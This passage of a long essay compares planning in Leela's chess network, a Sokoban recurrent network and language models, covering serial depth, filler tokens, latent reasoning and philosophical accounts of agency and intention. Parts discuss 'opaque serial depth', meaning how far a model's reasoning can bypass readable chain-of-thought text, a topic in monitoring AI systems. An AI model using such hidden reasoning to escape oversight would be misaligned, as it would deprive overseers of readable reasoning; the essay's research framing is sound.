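| Serial steps | 15 layers per move | 9 layers per game step | Up to *L* × *T* for *L* layers and *T* tokens | 15 layers per position examined |
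| What becomes fixed on the way | Nothing before the move | Only the moves it makes | Every sampled token | The positions in the tree, but not their values |
| How the plan changes | Later layers outweigh earlier ones | Later ticks erase and extend routes | The model writes a correction | New visits change the averages |
| Can an outsider read it? | Partly, with probes | Mostly, with probes or path channels | Yes, though the words may not match the computation | Yes |
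| Can an outsider edit it? | Edits change a move's odds, but nobody has swapped one plan for another | Edits produced the intended action in 88% of tests | Easily, with uncertain effects on the answer | Easily, with effects that follow from the program |

In the knight position, Leela's network holds information about the rook's mate at h4 for a few layers and loses it when the pass ends. The engine stores the position after the rook's move, and the rules of chess guarantee that this position is legal and is mate. A language model might write that the rook will mate on h4, and the sentence would stay in the text even if the model was wrong about the board. The DRC's equivalent is an arrow on a square, which can last for dozens of game steps or disappear at the next tick.

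### Counting the steps

Steps are serial if each needs the result of the one before. Layers are a rough unit for counting serial steps, since a DRC layer does less than a transformer layer.

Leela's network runs 15 layers per move, however hard the position. The DRC runs three layers three times per game step, for a total of nine. Six thinking steps before the first move add 54, so it runs 63 layers before moving. On the large level that needed 128 thinking steps, those steps added 1,152 layers.

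The longest chain of steps in the DRC is the number of layers times the number of ticks, because the third layer sends its output back to the first at the next tick. Many recurrent networks lack this connection, so a result can only move up a layer or on to the next tick. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) shows that the longest chain in such a network grows with the number of layers plus the number of ticks. With three layers and 21 ticks, that is about 24 steps instead of 63.

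A language model with *L* layers that writes *T* tokens has up to *L* × *T* serial steps. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, so 1,000 tokens allow 64,000 steps. A calculation can use all of them only if it goes through the tokens. Only higher layers can read the activations that a layer stores, so a path that avoids the tokens has at most 64 steps, however long the text. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls these stored activations "depth-frozen". The 1,000 tokens carry about 17,000 bits in total, roughly a fifth of what the top layer's activations for a single position take up at 16 bits per number.

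The engine has a similar bottleneck. If it examines 2,048 positions one after another, it runs 30,720 layers in total, but each pass starts with only the board position and returns only move probabilities and an estimate of the game's result.

These figures are upper limits, and a network may be unable to use all its steps, as the DRC's failures on large zigzag levels show.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

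Complexity theory models a pass as a circuit of simple gates and studies how the circuit must grow with the length of the input. A transformer's pass gets wider as the input gets longer, but its depth stays fixed. Earlier proofs had shown that such a pass can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. Such circuits can do many steps in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence.

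Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the model gains by writing tokens before it answers. A useful example is route-finding on a map of one-way streets, where the task is to decide whether any route leads from A to B. If *n* is the length of the input, their results are as follows:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
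|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which exclude one-way route-finding |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more, and still not one-way route-finding |
| About *n* | Anything a finite-state machine can do, such as tracking a situation through a list of changes |
| About *n*² | One-way route-finding |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

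The exclusions depend on standard conjectures that certain complexity classes differ. The positive results show that an idealised transformer with suitable weights exists, but they don't show that training would find those weights.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested the limit on a task that amounts to tracking five cards through a list of rearrangements. There are 60 possible final arrangements, so guessing succeeds one time in 60. They trained small transformers, most with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Networks that wrote down the arrangement after each step solved lists of every length. When the team erased this text before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Networks that never wrote anything could follow only short lists, though more layers let them follow longer ones.

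Instead of writing one arrangement at a time, a network could combine neighbouring changes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, reducing 128 changes to one in seven rounds. A pass with enough layers could in principle do this for 128 changes, but no fixed number of layers would be enough for sequences of every length.

The same team erased the chains of thought of open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, which lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing everything, while shuffling whole sentences did not lower it. These results are weaker evidence that the models needed to write, because nobody knows how well a single pass could do on these problems. When the team kept only the beginning of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. The last pass may therefore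 have done little more than find the answer in the text.

The theory implies that a single pass will fail on some planning problems once they are large enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that planning in Markov decision processes, where actions have partly random results, is one such problem. They expect a network of limited depth to struggle to do much planning in one pass. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so even a chain of thought of polynomial length would not be enough for every level unless every problem in PSPACE can be solved in polynomial time.

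The theorems do not directly limit Leela's network. A chessboard always has 64 squares, so the input does not grow, and an enormous table could in principle list the best move for every position. In practice, the network's 15 layers and modest number of weights limit it.

### The case for a difference in kind

The theory supports one difference in kind, between a process with a fixed number of steps and one that can continue for as long as the problem requires. But this does not separate hidden planning from written planning, because the DRC can also keep running. If written planning is different in kind, the difference must come from the symbols it uses.

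A token is one item from a fixed list, so once the program has sampled "h4", every later pass receives exactly that token, however many tokens come in between. A continuous state can drift, though training can reduce this. Wang and colleagues built a language model that feeds its top-layer state back to its first layer. A version trained with at most two passes in a row became unstable when it ran for longer, but using three passes in 3% of the training batches was enough to keep it stable over at least 30 passes.

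Sampling also forces a choice, whether the program picks a token at random or always takes the most probable one. If a model gives two continuations equal probability, only one enters the text, while a hidden state can hold both, as the DRC's does when two routes are equally good. But the DRC soon settles on one route too, without any sampling, and it can return to the other if the first runs into a wall.

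Finally, a plan in tokens is written in words that people also use. A language model learns to use words by predicting human writing, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that it should use them in roughly the human sense. They add that training for correct answers weakens this argument, because the model then also learns to choose words that help it reach those answers.

These properties can occur separately. The engine's tree is public, but the program builds it without sampling or using words. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) introduces *abstract chain of thought*, in which a model reasons in new discrete tokens that have no human meaning. A text diffusion model uses ordinary words but can still change them, because it drafts a whole passage at once and then revises it repeatedly.

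People can disagree even about whether a step is readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define *opaque serial depth* as the longest chain of computation that passes through no interpretable intermediate result. They count elementary operations instead of layers, so adding *n* numbers in pairs takes about log<sub>2</sub> *n* steps. The language model Gemma 3 27B has an opaque serial depth of at most 11,662. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies the measure to a text diffusion model. The diffusion model's upper bound is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if the intermediate drafts and the vectors passed along with them count as unreadable, but 1.1 times if they count as readable.

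### Extra tokens without a written plan

Filler tokens show what extra passes contribute when the added text contains no information about the problem. The model reads a question, then a row of dots or a counting sequence, and then answers. Because filler cannot carry a result back to the first layer, it gives the model more positions to work at in parallel but no more layers in sequence.

Filler helps with problems that require checking many combinations. A model checking whether any three numbers in a list of 20 add up to zero could use 8,000 filler positions, one for each ordered choice of three. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) shows that small transformers can learn to solve problems with this structure perfectly with filler but not without it. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that idealised transformers with a polynomial amount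 of filler can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, so by this standard filler does not take a model beyond what fixed depth allows.

Large language models can benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave two open models questions such as what 3*da* − 79 is if *ab* = 51 and *da* = 2*ab* − 21. Solving this takes four steps, which give 102, 81, 243 and 164. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such questions from 31% to 61%.

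Using the logit lens, Brauer and colleagues found the intermediate values at the filler positions, in the same order from earlier to later layers as when the model answered without filler. When the model wrote out its reasoning instead, each value appeared just before it was written. The team concludes that computing over filler is more like an ordinary single pass spread over more positions than like a written derivation.

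The hidden values also affected the answer. The team took pairs of questions that differed in one intermediate value and copied the stored activations at the filler positions from one question to the other. This changed the answer in 34.7% of cases but produced the other question's answer in only 6.4%, so editing the activations this way is far less precise than editing the DRC's plan.

The benefit of filler varies widely. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that filler helped Qwen3-235B count variables but not do arithmetic, and that filler never matched a written chain of thought. On four-digit multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5%, while lists of animals or fruits reduced it almost to zero. In *Think Fast* (2026), filler had almost no effect on frontier models across a range of benchmarks, although repeating the question helped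 some slightly.

Filler is therefore weak evidence for a continuum between hidden and written planning. A model can compute something useful while it produces meaningless text, but that computation is still the kind that fits in one pass.

### Reasoning that returns to the first layer without words

Models that reason in continuous states are a better intermediate case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a method that Hao and others proposed in 2024, in which the last layer's output becomes the next input to the first layer, with no token in between. After *T* steps, a model with *L* layers has gone through *L* × *T* layers, as many as if it had written *T* tokens. The loop from the last layer to the first also resembles the DRC's.

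The full-bandwidth transformer keeps both channels. If *e*<sub>t</sub> stands for the sampled token as a list of numbers and *h*<sub>t−1</sub> is the top layer's output from the previous pass, the next input is

$$u_t = W^H h_{t-1} \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

The matrices *W*<sup>H</sup> and *W*<sup>G</sup> are learned. The function *σ* maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so the token controls how much of each part of the state gets through. Wang and colleagues trained billion-parameter models of this kind, which matched or came close to standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text. Their models also often wrote shorter reasoning, as we would expect if some of the work had moved from the text into the state.

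Wang and colleagues stress that this adds no serial depth, since each token still takes one run through the layers. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, single out the design as one that could greatly increase *opaque* depth. Both are right, because opaque depth counts only the steps between passes through tokens. With 64 layers and 1,000 tokens, the longest chain has 64,000 steps in either design. A standard model can take at most 64 of those steps before the chain passes through a token, but in a full-bandwidth model all 64,000 can bypass the tokens, even while the model writes ordinary text.

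Looped transformers add depth within a single pass by running some layers more than once. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its second and third layers three times, so the data go through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4. That is eight steps, as in an ordinary eight-layer model, but with fewer separate weights. Looping a fixed number of times is therefore no bigger a change than adding layers. Sheffield and colleagues cite a design by Geiping and others (2025) that can vary the length of its passes.

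Hidden computation can go beyond the limit of fixed depth if the number of loops grows with the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that, with enough filler tokens, about log *n* loops are sufficient for one-way route-finding. A model can solve this problem as it grows either by writing about *n*² tokens or by looping about log *n* times without writing anything. The two methods need not follow the same procedure, because the looped model does more of the work in parallel.

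Looping may already be in commercial use. Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI had used it in part of its Astra model. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra would still depend on text for long calculations, like an ordinary model with more layers. But Sheffield and colleagues point out that opaque depth has grown so slowly in open models that even a doubling would equal years of growth.

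### The case for a difference of degree

These designs cover much of the range between a single pass and written reasoning, which is one argument that the difference is one of degree. Another is that planning in different places can follow the same pattern of proposing, testing and revising. The DRC erases routes that run into walls, the engine turns away from lines that end badly, and a language model can reject a step it has written and try another.

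The three systems test plans in different ways, which affects how reliable the results are. The chess engine applies the rules exactly, the DRC only detects obstacles on its map, and a language model relies on conclusions it draws from the text, and those conclusions may be false.

Leela's network fits the pattern less well. Its last layers do change its choice of move, but apparently because of a general preference for safety, and no experiment has shown the network detecting that a line of play fails and repairing it. This may be specific to Leela, since preliminary evidence suggests that the Sokoban ResNet refines a rough plan within a single pass.

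Training can also move work into a single pass. Leela's network learned from the results of tree searches, and Sheffield and colleagues describe work by Deng and others that trains language models to do in one pass what previously took several written steps. If a model can learn to solve the same problem either way, planning in tokens and planning inside a pass look like versions of one ability. But the model could reach the same answer by a different process, and p.b.'s objection about learned patterns applies here too.

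### Where the definition of planning matters

Several of the differences hold on any definition of planning. A single pass has a fixed number of serial steps. A token carries far less information than the state that produced it. Tokens remain in the text unchanged, while activations in a recurrent state can fade or be overwritten. The limits on what a fixed-depth network can compute are nearly as certain, since they depend only on conjectures that most complexity theorists accept.

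Whether these are different kinds of planning depends on what planning requires. If it only requires that representations of future actions help choose the present one, all four systems can plan, though they differ in how far ahead and how reliably they do it. If an agent must also evaluate its plans, as Bush and colleagues require, there is evidence that the DRC and the engine plan, but not yet that Leela's network does. A language model meets this requirement when its answer depends on the steps it has written and checked. Only the engine meets the older definition from reinforcement learning, which requires a separate model of the world.

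None of these definitions separates hidden plans from written ones. A definition could separate them by requiring a plan to consist of symbols that others can read, but it would then exclude Haiku's choice of "rabbit" before writing the line and every plan a person makes without putting it into words.

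## Does planning inside a pass make the pass an agent?

In the knight position, a single pass of Leela's network represents the rook's arrival on h4, and this representation makes the network more likely to move the knight to g6. The network Jenner and colleagues studied works without a search program and has no memory of earlier positions. Its weights do nothing until a program runs them. If anything here plans, and so might be an agent, the pass is the obvious candidate.

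The argument for treating the pass as an agent is that it represents future actions, that these representations help cause the present choice, and that nothing outside the pass does the planning. The experiments support the first two claims, at least in the selected puzzles. The third is true at the moment of choice, although training largely shaped how the pass plans.

Even so, planning can happen in a pass without the pass being what plans. When a train of thought leads a chess player to a sacrifice, we say that the player chose it, not the train of thought. A pass might similarly be something that happens in an agent. Researchers in reinforcement learning routinely call trained policies agents, but that usage doesn't settle the question. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, a LessWrong post, traces it back to at least 1995, before anyone could have based it on evidence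 about deep networks.

### Goals as patterns in behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them helps us predict what it does. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, adopts the idea for the simplest kind of goal and repeats Dennett's example of a chess program, which we can sometimes understand better by supposing it wants to capture the opponent's queen. A pocket calculator has no goals in this sense, because supposing it wants to get its sums right adds nothing to our predictions.

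Leela's network easily meets this test, since anyone who assumes that it is trying to win can predict many of its moves. But this would be equally true if it played by heuristics alone, so look-ahead has no special importance under the intentional stance. The stance also favours treating the network, rather than the pass, as the agent. In Dung's version, a system with a goal aims for some state in many kinds of situation and keeps aiming for it when something interferes. A single pass handles one situation and produces one output. Any claim about what would have happened on another board is a claim about the weights, which all the passes share.

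Dung thinks agency involves more than this and describes it along five dimensions. The table shows how they apply to one Leela pass and to the DRC as it plays a level.

| Dimension | What it involves | One Leela pass | The DRC over a level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in many situations | One situation and one output | Works towards the targets and can find another way when a wall blocks a route |
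| Autonomy | Starting its own activity and learning about the world | Runs when a program supplies a position | Keeps acting once the level starts, with fixed weights |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | Contributes one move to a game | Makes many moves, but only in a simulated world |
| Planning | A learned sensitivity to what will be useful later | Disputed, because it learned from the results of searches | Learned from reward |
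| Intentionality | Having beliefs and reflecting on one's reasons | No evidence | No evidence |

Dung does not combine the five dimensions into a single score, since one system may be more agentic than another in some respects and less in others. But he holds that without at least minimal goal-directedness, the other four do not count toward agency. So if a pass is too brief to have a goal, the planning inside it cannot make it an agent.

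### What if the moves had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues try to distinguish systems that act for the sake of an outcome from those whose output happens to be useful. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change size if the pipe were wider. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

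In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three icy squares. It ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. There is cheese on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Changing *q* to 0.1 swaps the two figures, and so does changing *p* to 0.25. A mouse that learned of either change would go left instead, so it counts as an agent.

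Suppose a new rule of chess allowed rooks to move at most two squares. The rook on d4 could no longer reach h4, and White would lose the knight for nothing. But the board would look the same, so Leela's network would compute the same activations and still play the knight to g6. A network trained under the new rule would learn to avoid that move. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about reinforcement learning in general: a trained policy with frozen weights is usually not an agent, but the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different world. The DRC's weights are frozen too, and it had no occasion during training to learn to handle new rules.

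Whether the pass counts as an agent depends on where we draw the line between a situation and the rules that govern it. When the experimenters put a piece on h6 that blocks the rook's check, the network largely abandons the knight move. We could say that it applies the same policy to a different board, or that it adapts because the knight move now has a different effect. In *Discovering Agents*, a post about the paper, the team accepts that what counts as a decision depends on which variables a modeller chooses. A reader objected that there is no clear boundary between variables that describe a situation and those that describe how it works, and thought most people would find it odd to say that a system and the process that created it together form an agent.

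If a change to the board counts as a change in circumstances, Leela's network adapts to its circumstances, and so does the DRC when a new wall blocks its route. But testing Leela this way means comparing passes on two different boards, so it is the network running both passes that adapts, not either pass alone.

### A goal learned over many passes

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, also bases agency on training, but accepts that a frozen network can be an agent. In his view, an agent's outputs must result from learning that is sensitive to *instrumental value*, meaning that it takes account of how one output leads to later inputs and to better results over a whole episode. His main example is the DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games. It estimates the value *Q* of each action *a* in each state *s*, and after acting it adjusts the estimate in the direction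 of the error

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

where *R* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the new state, *a′* is the best action there, and *γ* is a factor that discounts later rewards. Suppose an action earns nothing at once but leads to a state worth 10. If *γ* is 0.9 and the action's current estimate is 2, the error is 0 + 9 − 2 = 7, so the estimate rises. Over many repetitions, credit for a reward passes back to the actions that made it possible. Butlin argues that this history gives the network a goal, and that the network keeps the goal when training stops.

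The DRC fits this account. Its training algorithm was different, but it also learned from reward over whole levels, in which the player may have to take a long detour before a push earns any reward.

Leela is a harder case. Butlin argues that a network trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement-learning agent's moves is not an agent, however well it plays. Instrumental value explains why the moves in its training data are good, but the learning process only compares each output with the correct answer. The Leela network learned in this way from an earlier model's searches. Yet as Sandmann and colleagues describe, those searches came from games that a Leela network had played against itself, and they selected moves by what they led to. Butlin's definition does not say whether the relevant process is the whole cycle of play, search and training, which is sensitive to instrumental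 value, or only this network's own training, in which case Leela is a copy.

Butlin discusses a case very close to look-ahead inside a pass, in which a language model might choose its next word partly by considering which words could follow. He says this would not be agency if it served only to predict the next word more accurately, without any aim of influencing later inputs. Leela's look-ahead seems to have developed in a similar way, because it helped the network match the visit counts for the current position.

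The case for calling a single pass an agent depends on defining action by the reasoning just before it. Butlin rejects this definition, objecting that it cannot distinguish the DQN from an image classifier, since neither reasons much before producing an output. A defender of the pass could accept this and say that neither is an agent. But then a network that learned to pursue a high score over thousands of games would not be an agent, while a single run of Leela's network might be.

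*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) sets a higher standard, arguing that current AI systems lack genuine agency partly because they operate within the limits of pre-programmed objectives. This would exclude both Leela and the DRC. But the origin of a goal seems a weak reason on its own to deny agency, because animals do not choose their basic needs either. It is a better reason to look beyond the pass. Whatever goal Leela has, training formed it over a vast number of passes, and any one pass only uses the result.

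### Which part decided?

In forgotten puzzles, the winning move ranks first at an intermediate layer but no longer does by the end of the pass. Suppose a pass is an agent because its representations of future moves help cause its choice. Then it is unclear what made the choice in these puzzles, where those representations had an effect but another influence outweighed them. The final feed-forward step settled the output in most of these puzzles, but it only transforms the information already on each square, so it is a poor candidate for an agent.

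The value head adds to the difficulty. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it estimates a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network plays. It makes these estimates in separate passes, one for the position after each move. In these puzzles, the network therefore chooses a move in one pass that it rates below the correct move in other passes.

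This kind of conflict does not rule out agency. A person may work out a bold move and then lose their nerve, and we still say that one person decided, because that person was capable of both the calculation and the caution before the decision and remains so afterwards. Leela's network likewise has both tendencies from one move to the next. The overrides are therefore a bigger problem for the view that the agent is the look-ahead mechanism than for the view that it is the network.

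### Moves left to other passes

In Bratman's theory, a plan must do more than influence a choice. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman treats intentions as parts of larger, incomplete plans that organise what people do over time. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he gives two reasons why people form intentions instead of making each decision when it comes up. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to settle some questions in advance, and people need to coordinate with others and with their own later activities.

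His example is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, which raises the question of how to get to the airport. His plan to meet a friend that afternoon rules out the afternoon limousine but leaves open a taxi or a bus. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, identifies three features of intentions in the 1987 book: they control conduct when the time comes, they resist reconsideration, and they provide a starting point for further reasoning.

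Leela's representation of the rook's move cannot do any of this once the pass is over, because the activations are gone. After Black captures on g6, the next pass starts from the new board, and the network has to find the rook move again. It usually will, since Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles in which the network also gets the player's later moves right. The earlier pass affects the later one only through the board, even though the moves look from the outside like a plan being carried out. If another move scored slightly higher in the later pass, nothing would commit the network to h4.

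If the pass is the agent, the rook move isn't one of its own future actions, because a different pass will make it. A general can plan what other people will do because he gives them orders, but a Leela pass leaves no instructions for the next one. Its representation of the rook move is closer to a forecast of what another pass will do than to an intention.

Experiments with artificial agents show when it is useful to commit to a plan. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* describes Tileworld, a grid rather like Sokoban in which an agent pushes tiles into holes that appear at random. Kinny and Georgeff used a variant of it to compare agents that reconsidered their plans at every step with agents that always finished what they had started. Finishing the plan worked better when the world changed slowly, because the agents wasted no time deliberating again, but constant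 reconsideration worked better when the world changed very fast. Leela reconsiders at every move, and committing to a plan would save it no computation, because each pass runs through the same 15 layers whether or not an earlier pass has settled anything.

### A plan that outlasts the step

The DRC solved far fewer levels when Taufeeque and colleagues removed the plan it had carried over from earlier steps. That plan has much of the structure Bratman describes. It controls conduct, because the network reads its next action from the arrow on the player's square. It also guides further planning, because once the network has a route for a box, it has to work out how the player can get behind the box, just as someone who plans to take the flight has to work out how to reach the airport. The long-term channels can hold a later push while the network is still settling an earlier one.

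Editing the arrows changes the network's action while the board stays the same, as we would expect if they were intentions rather than just forecasts of what the network will do. The DRC also settles on one of two equally good routes. Bratman notes in *Two Faces of Intention* that people's plans sometimes settle the choice between several conflicting options that are equally attractive.

The Sokoban network can revise its plans. Bush and colleagues found that it rerouted when a new wall blocked its way, but sometimes kept its old route when a shortcut opened. Makowski distinguishes *inertia*, a passive tendency to stay the same, from reasonable stability, which includes a readiness to reconsider. Keeping the longer route could be either. Bratman says it can be reasonable to keep a plan that one would drop on reflection, if the drawbacks of reconsidering would outweigh the benefits. People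 don't have to deliberate each time about whether to reconsider. They mostly rely on habits, which are reasonable if they serve them well in the long run.

The DRC's persistence might be such a habit, since training selected for reward over whole levels. An experimenter could test this by varying how many steps the shortcut saves. If the network switched more often when the shortcut saved more, its persistence would look less like inertia. Without such a test, the evidence shows that the DRC keeps and revises plans, but not that it does so reasonably.

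The best candidate for what holds this plan is the network as it runs through one level, with a hidden state that connects its steps. A single game step is too short, because the plan may include a push 40 steps away. The weights last long enough, but they are the same in every level and could run in two levels at once, with a different plan in each. Butlin similarly attributes agency to particular running systems, not to algorithms.

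The comparison with the DRC also weakens the case for calling a Leela pass an agent. Each step of the DRC runs nine layers, extends and corrects a plan, and ends in an action, yet we have little reason to call each step a separate agent, because the plan spans the whole episode. A Leela pass seems a better candidate mainly because its plan isn't part of a longer process in the network, but the lack of a longer process doesn't make the pass an agent.

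### Does an agent need lasting plans?

Someone who thinks a single pass can be an agent could reply that Bratman's standard is too high. He describes the planning of agents like us, who have limited time and need to coordinate. A being with unlimited computing power might have little use for settled intentions, because it could decide everything afresh, but we would hardly deny that it was an agent. Butlin says explicitly that making plans is not essential to agency. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency by the ability to model the counterfactual outcomes of one's actions, which does not obviously require a plan to persist.

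*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) challenges Bratman more directly, using *model-based* reinforcement learning, in which a system learns what its actions lead to and simulates their results before choosing. In some experiments, a first choice affects which options are likely to be available for a second. First choices shift when the experimenter changes those probabilities or the second-stage rewards, as they should if the chooser simulates both stages. On this view, planning is the simulation of outcomes. It selects ends and means together, so an intention need not come first and does not end deliberation.

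The reply answers the claim that Leela cannot be an agent because its plans do not last, but it doesn't show that the pass is the agent. Although the DQN doesn't need a lasting plan, it persists from one action to the next, receiving the results of each before acting again. Butlin's case for its agency depends on how it learned to perform over whole episodes. The equivalent for Leela would be the network playing through a game, if the network is more than a copy of an earlier system.

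Accounts of agency based on simulation give more support to treating the pass as an agent, because they focus on the moment of choice. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems which search forward with a model of their environment may reasonably be said to act for reasons. But these accounts require more than look-ahead. Nobody has shown that Leela's network represents the board as it would stand after the sacrifice, or that it evaluates that board. The DRC comes closer, since its kernels encode how a push moves a box. If researchers found a full simulation inside one Leela pass, the case for calling the pass an agent would be much stronger, although the pass would still be simulating moves that only later passes could make.

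## Who holds a plan that runs over many passes?

Suppose a language model has to prove a formula for all whole numbers. Near the start of its reasoning, it writes that it will prove the formula for powers of a single prime, show that the formula carries over to products, and then combine the two results. It follows this plan over the next 4,000 tokens. Each pass adds one token, often just a bracket or the word "so". A pass in the middle of the proof can read the outline, but the full strategy also includes choices that earlier passes made and details that later passes have yet to work out.

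The outline works much like a plan in Bratman's sense. It guides what the model writes, leaves the model to work out how to carry out each stage, and is normally kept until the proof is complete. This leaves open what holds the plan if no single pass contains it.

### Weights, passes, sequences and characters

The weights last long enough to hold the plan. But in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers denies that a user is talking to the model in the abstract sense, as a set of weights. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list his reasons: such a model need never run, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across conversations that no single description fits it. The second reason matters most for plans, because the weights are the same before the model writes the outline and after it finishes the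 proof, so they cannot be what changes when it adopts the plan.

At the other extreme, each pass might hold the plan in turn. Congdon comes close to this view in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), arguing that if anything like a conversational partner exists, it exists at the level of single tokens. Each token results from the text so far and the weights, and Congdon sees no need to add anything that lasts longer.

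A third candidate is the running sequence of passes, together with its text and stored activations. Philosophers draw its boundaries in two ways. A *virtual instance* is one model running through one conversation, on whatever hardware. A *thread*, which Chalmers prefers, can include several models. In the passage Congdon quotes, a thread is a series of instances in which each new instance receives the previous one's conversation history as its context.

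The last candidate is the character that the text portrays, such as a helpful assistant. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that such characters plausibly have beliefs, desires and intentions. They compare a character to a glider in the Game of Life, a shape that moves across a grid whose cells only switch on and off. If we can predict a conversation much more efficiently by attributing intentions to the character than by describing the computation, they think this may be enough for the intentions to be real.

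A character's plan can differ from the plan that guides the sequence. Suppose a model writes a novel in which a detective sets a trap, and the plot requires the trap to fail. The detective plans to catch the murderer, so the plan for the trap to fail must belong to something else. In the proof, the assistant's goal matches the direction of the text, so the difference is easy to overlook. Keeling and Street also hold that characters emerge as a user and a model try to predict each other. That account fits a conversation better than 4,000 tokens of reasoning to which no user contributes.

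Still, the character may influence which plans a sequence forms. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and others, who found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the model prefers a task. Activity along this direction is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email when the model acts as its usual assistant, but it is high for phishing when the model takes on an "evil" persona.

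Predicting behaviour well is not enough to show which candidate holds the plan. Chalmers attributes only *quasi-beliefs* and *quasi-desires* to language models, meaning that we can interpret their behaviour as if they had beliefs and desires. He grants that this standard is low, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map meets it. An observer could predict the next stage of the proof equally well by attributing the outline to the assistant, the thread or the virtual instance.

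### Holding a plan and being conscious

Much of the debate about these candidates concerns consciousness, not plans. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that chatbots create the illusion of a lasting conversation partner. In a passage that Keeling and Street quote, he imagines one step of a conversation running in a data centre in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Birch thinks only individual passes and physical implementations are plausible candidates for consciousness in these systems.

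Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, points out that a cluster of chips often interweaves the computations for many conversations. If one of these computations would produce consciousness when run alone, the cluster might contain many minds or at most one. Shiller finds both answers coherent and sees no clear way to choose between them.

The hardware might also matter to whether a mind lasts. Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, points out that particular circuits in a brain keep doing particular jobs for one mind, whereas a chip in a data centre does many jobs for many users. On some theories of personal identity, a person persists only if the physical basis of their basic mental capacities persists. On these theories, a language model running in a data centre may have no lasting subject.

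Running on many machines would not prevent a model from having a lasting plan. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a reply to Birch, borrows Chalmers's example of an online shopping cart, which keeps its contents although machines around the world implement it. A plan likewise needs something to preserve it and let it guide later steps, but it does not need a dedicated chip. A model's outline of a proof, for example, would guide the same proof if the model ran on a single home computer.

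The two questions could therefore have different answers. Companies make plans, but few people think a company is conscious. Christian List (2021) compares AI systems with such groups and treats conscious AI as a separate and still very hypothetical possibility. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes an argument by Simon that even if a transformer were conscious, its experience would belong to its internal computation and not necessarily to the character in its text. If so, the character might hold the plan without having the experience.

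### Four ways to disturb the proof

We can compare the candidates for what holds the plan by changing something after the model has written its outline. The table shows what each change would mean on each view.

| Candidate | Another model continues | Someone edits a line | The server rebuilds the activations | Two continuations start from one outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A different holder takes over | The plan changes but its holder does not | Nothing changes | One holder has two plans that may conflict |
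| Each pass | A new holder, as at every token | Later holders receive another plan | New passes repeat the old computation | Separate holders, so no conflict |
| Virtual instance | One holder ends and another begins | The holder has a plan it did not form | The same holder resumes, or a copy replaces it | Two holders share a past |
| Thread | The same holder continues | The holder has a plan it did not form | The same holder continues | Two threads share a beginning |
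| Character | The same holder, if the new model portrays it the same way | The same holder, if the edit fits the character | The same holder continues | One character with two plans, or two characters |

### Another model finishes the proof

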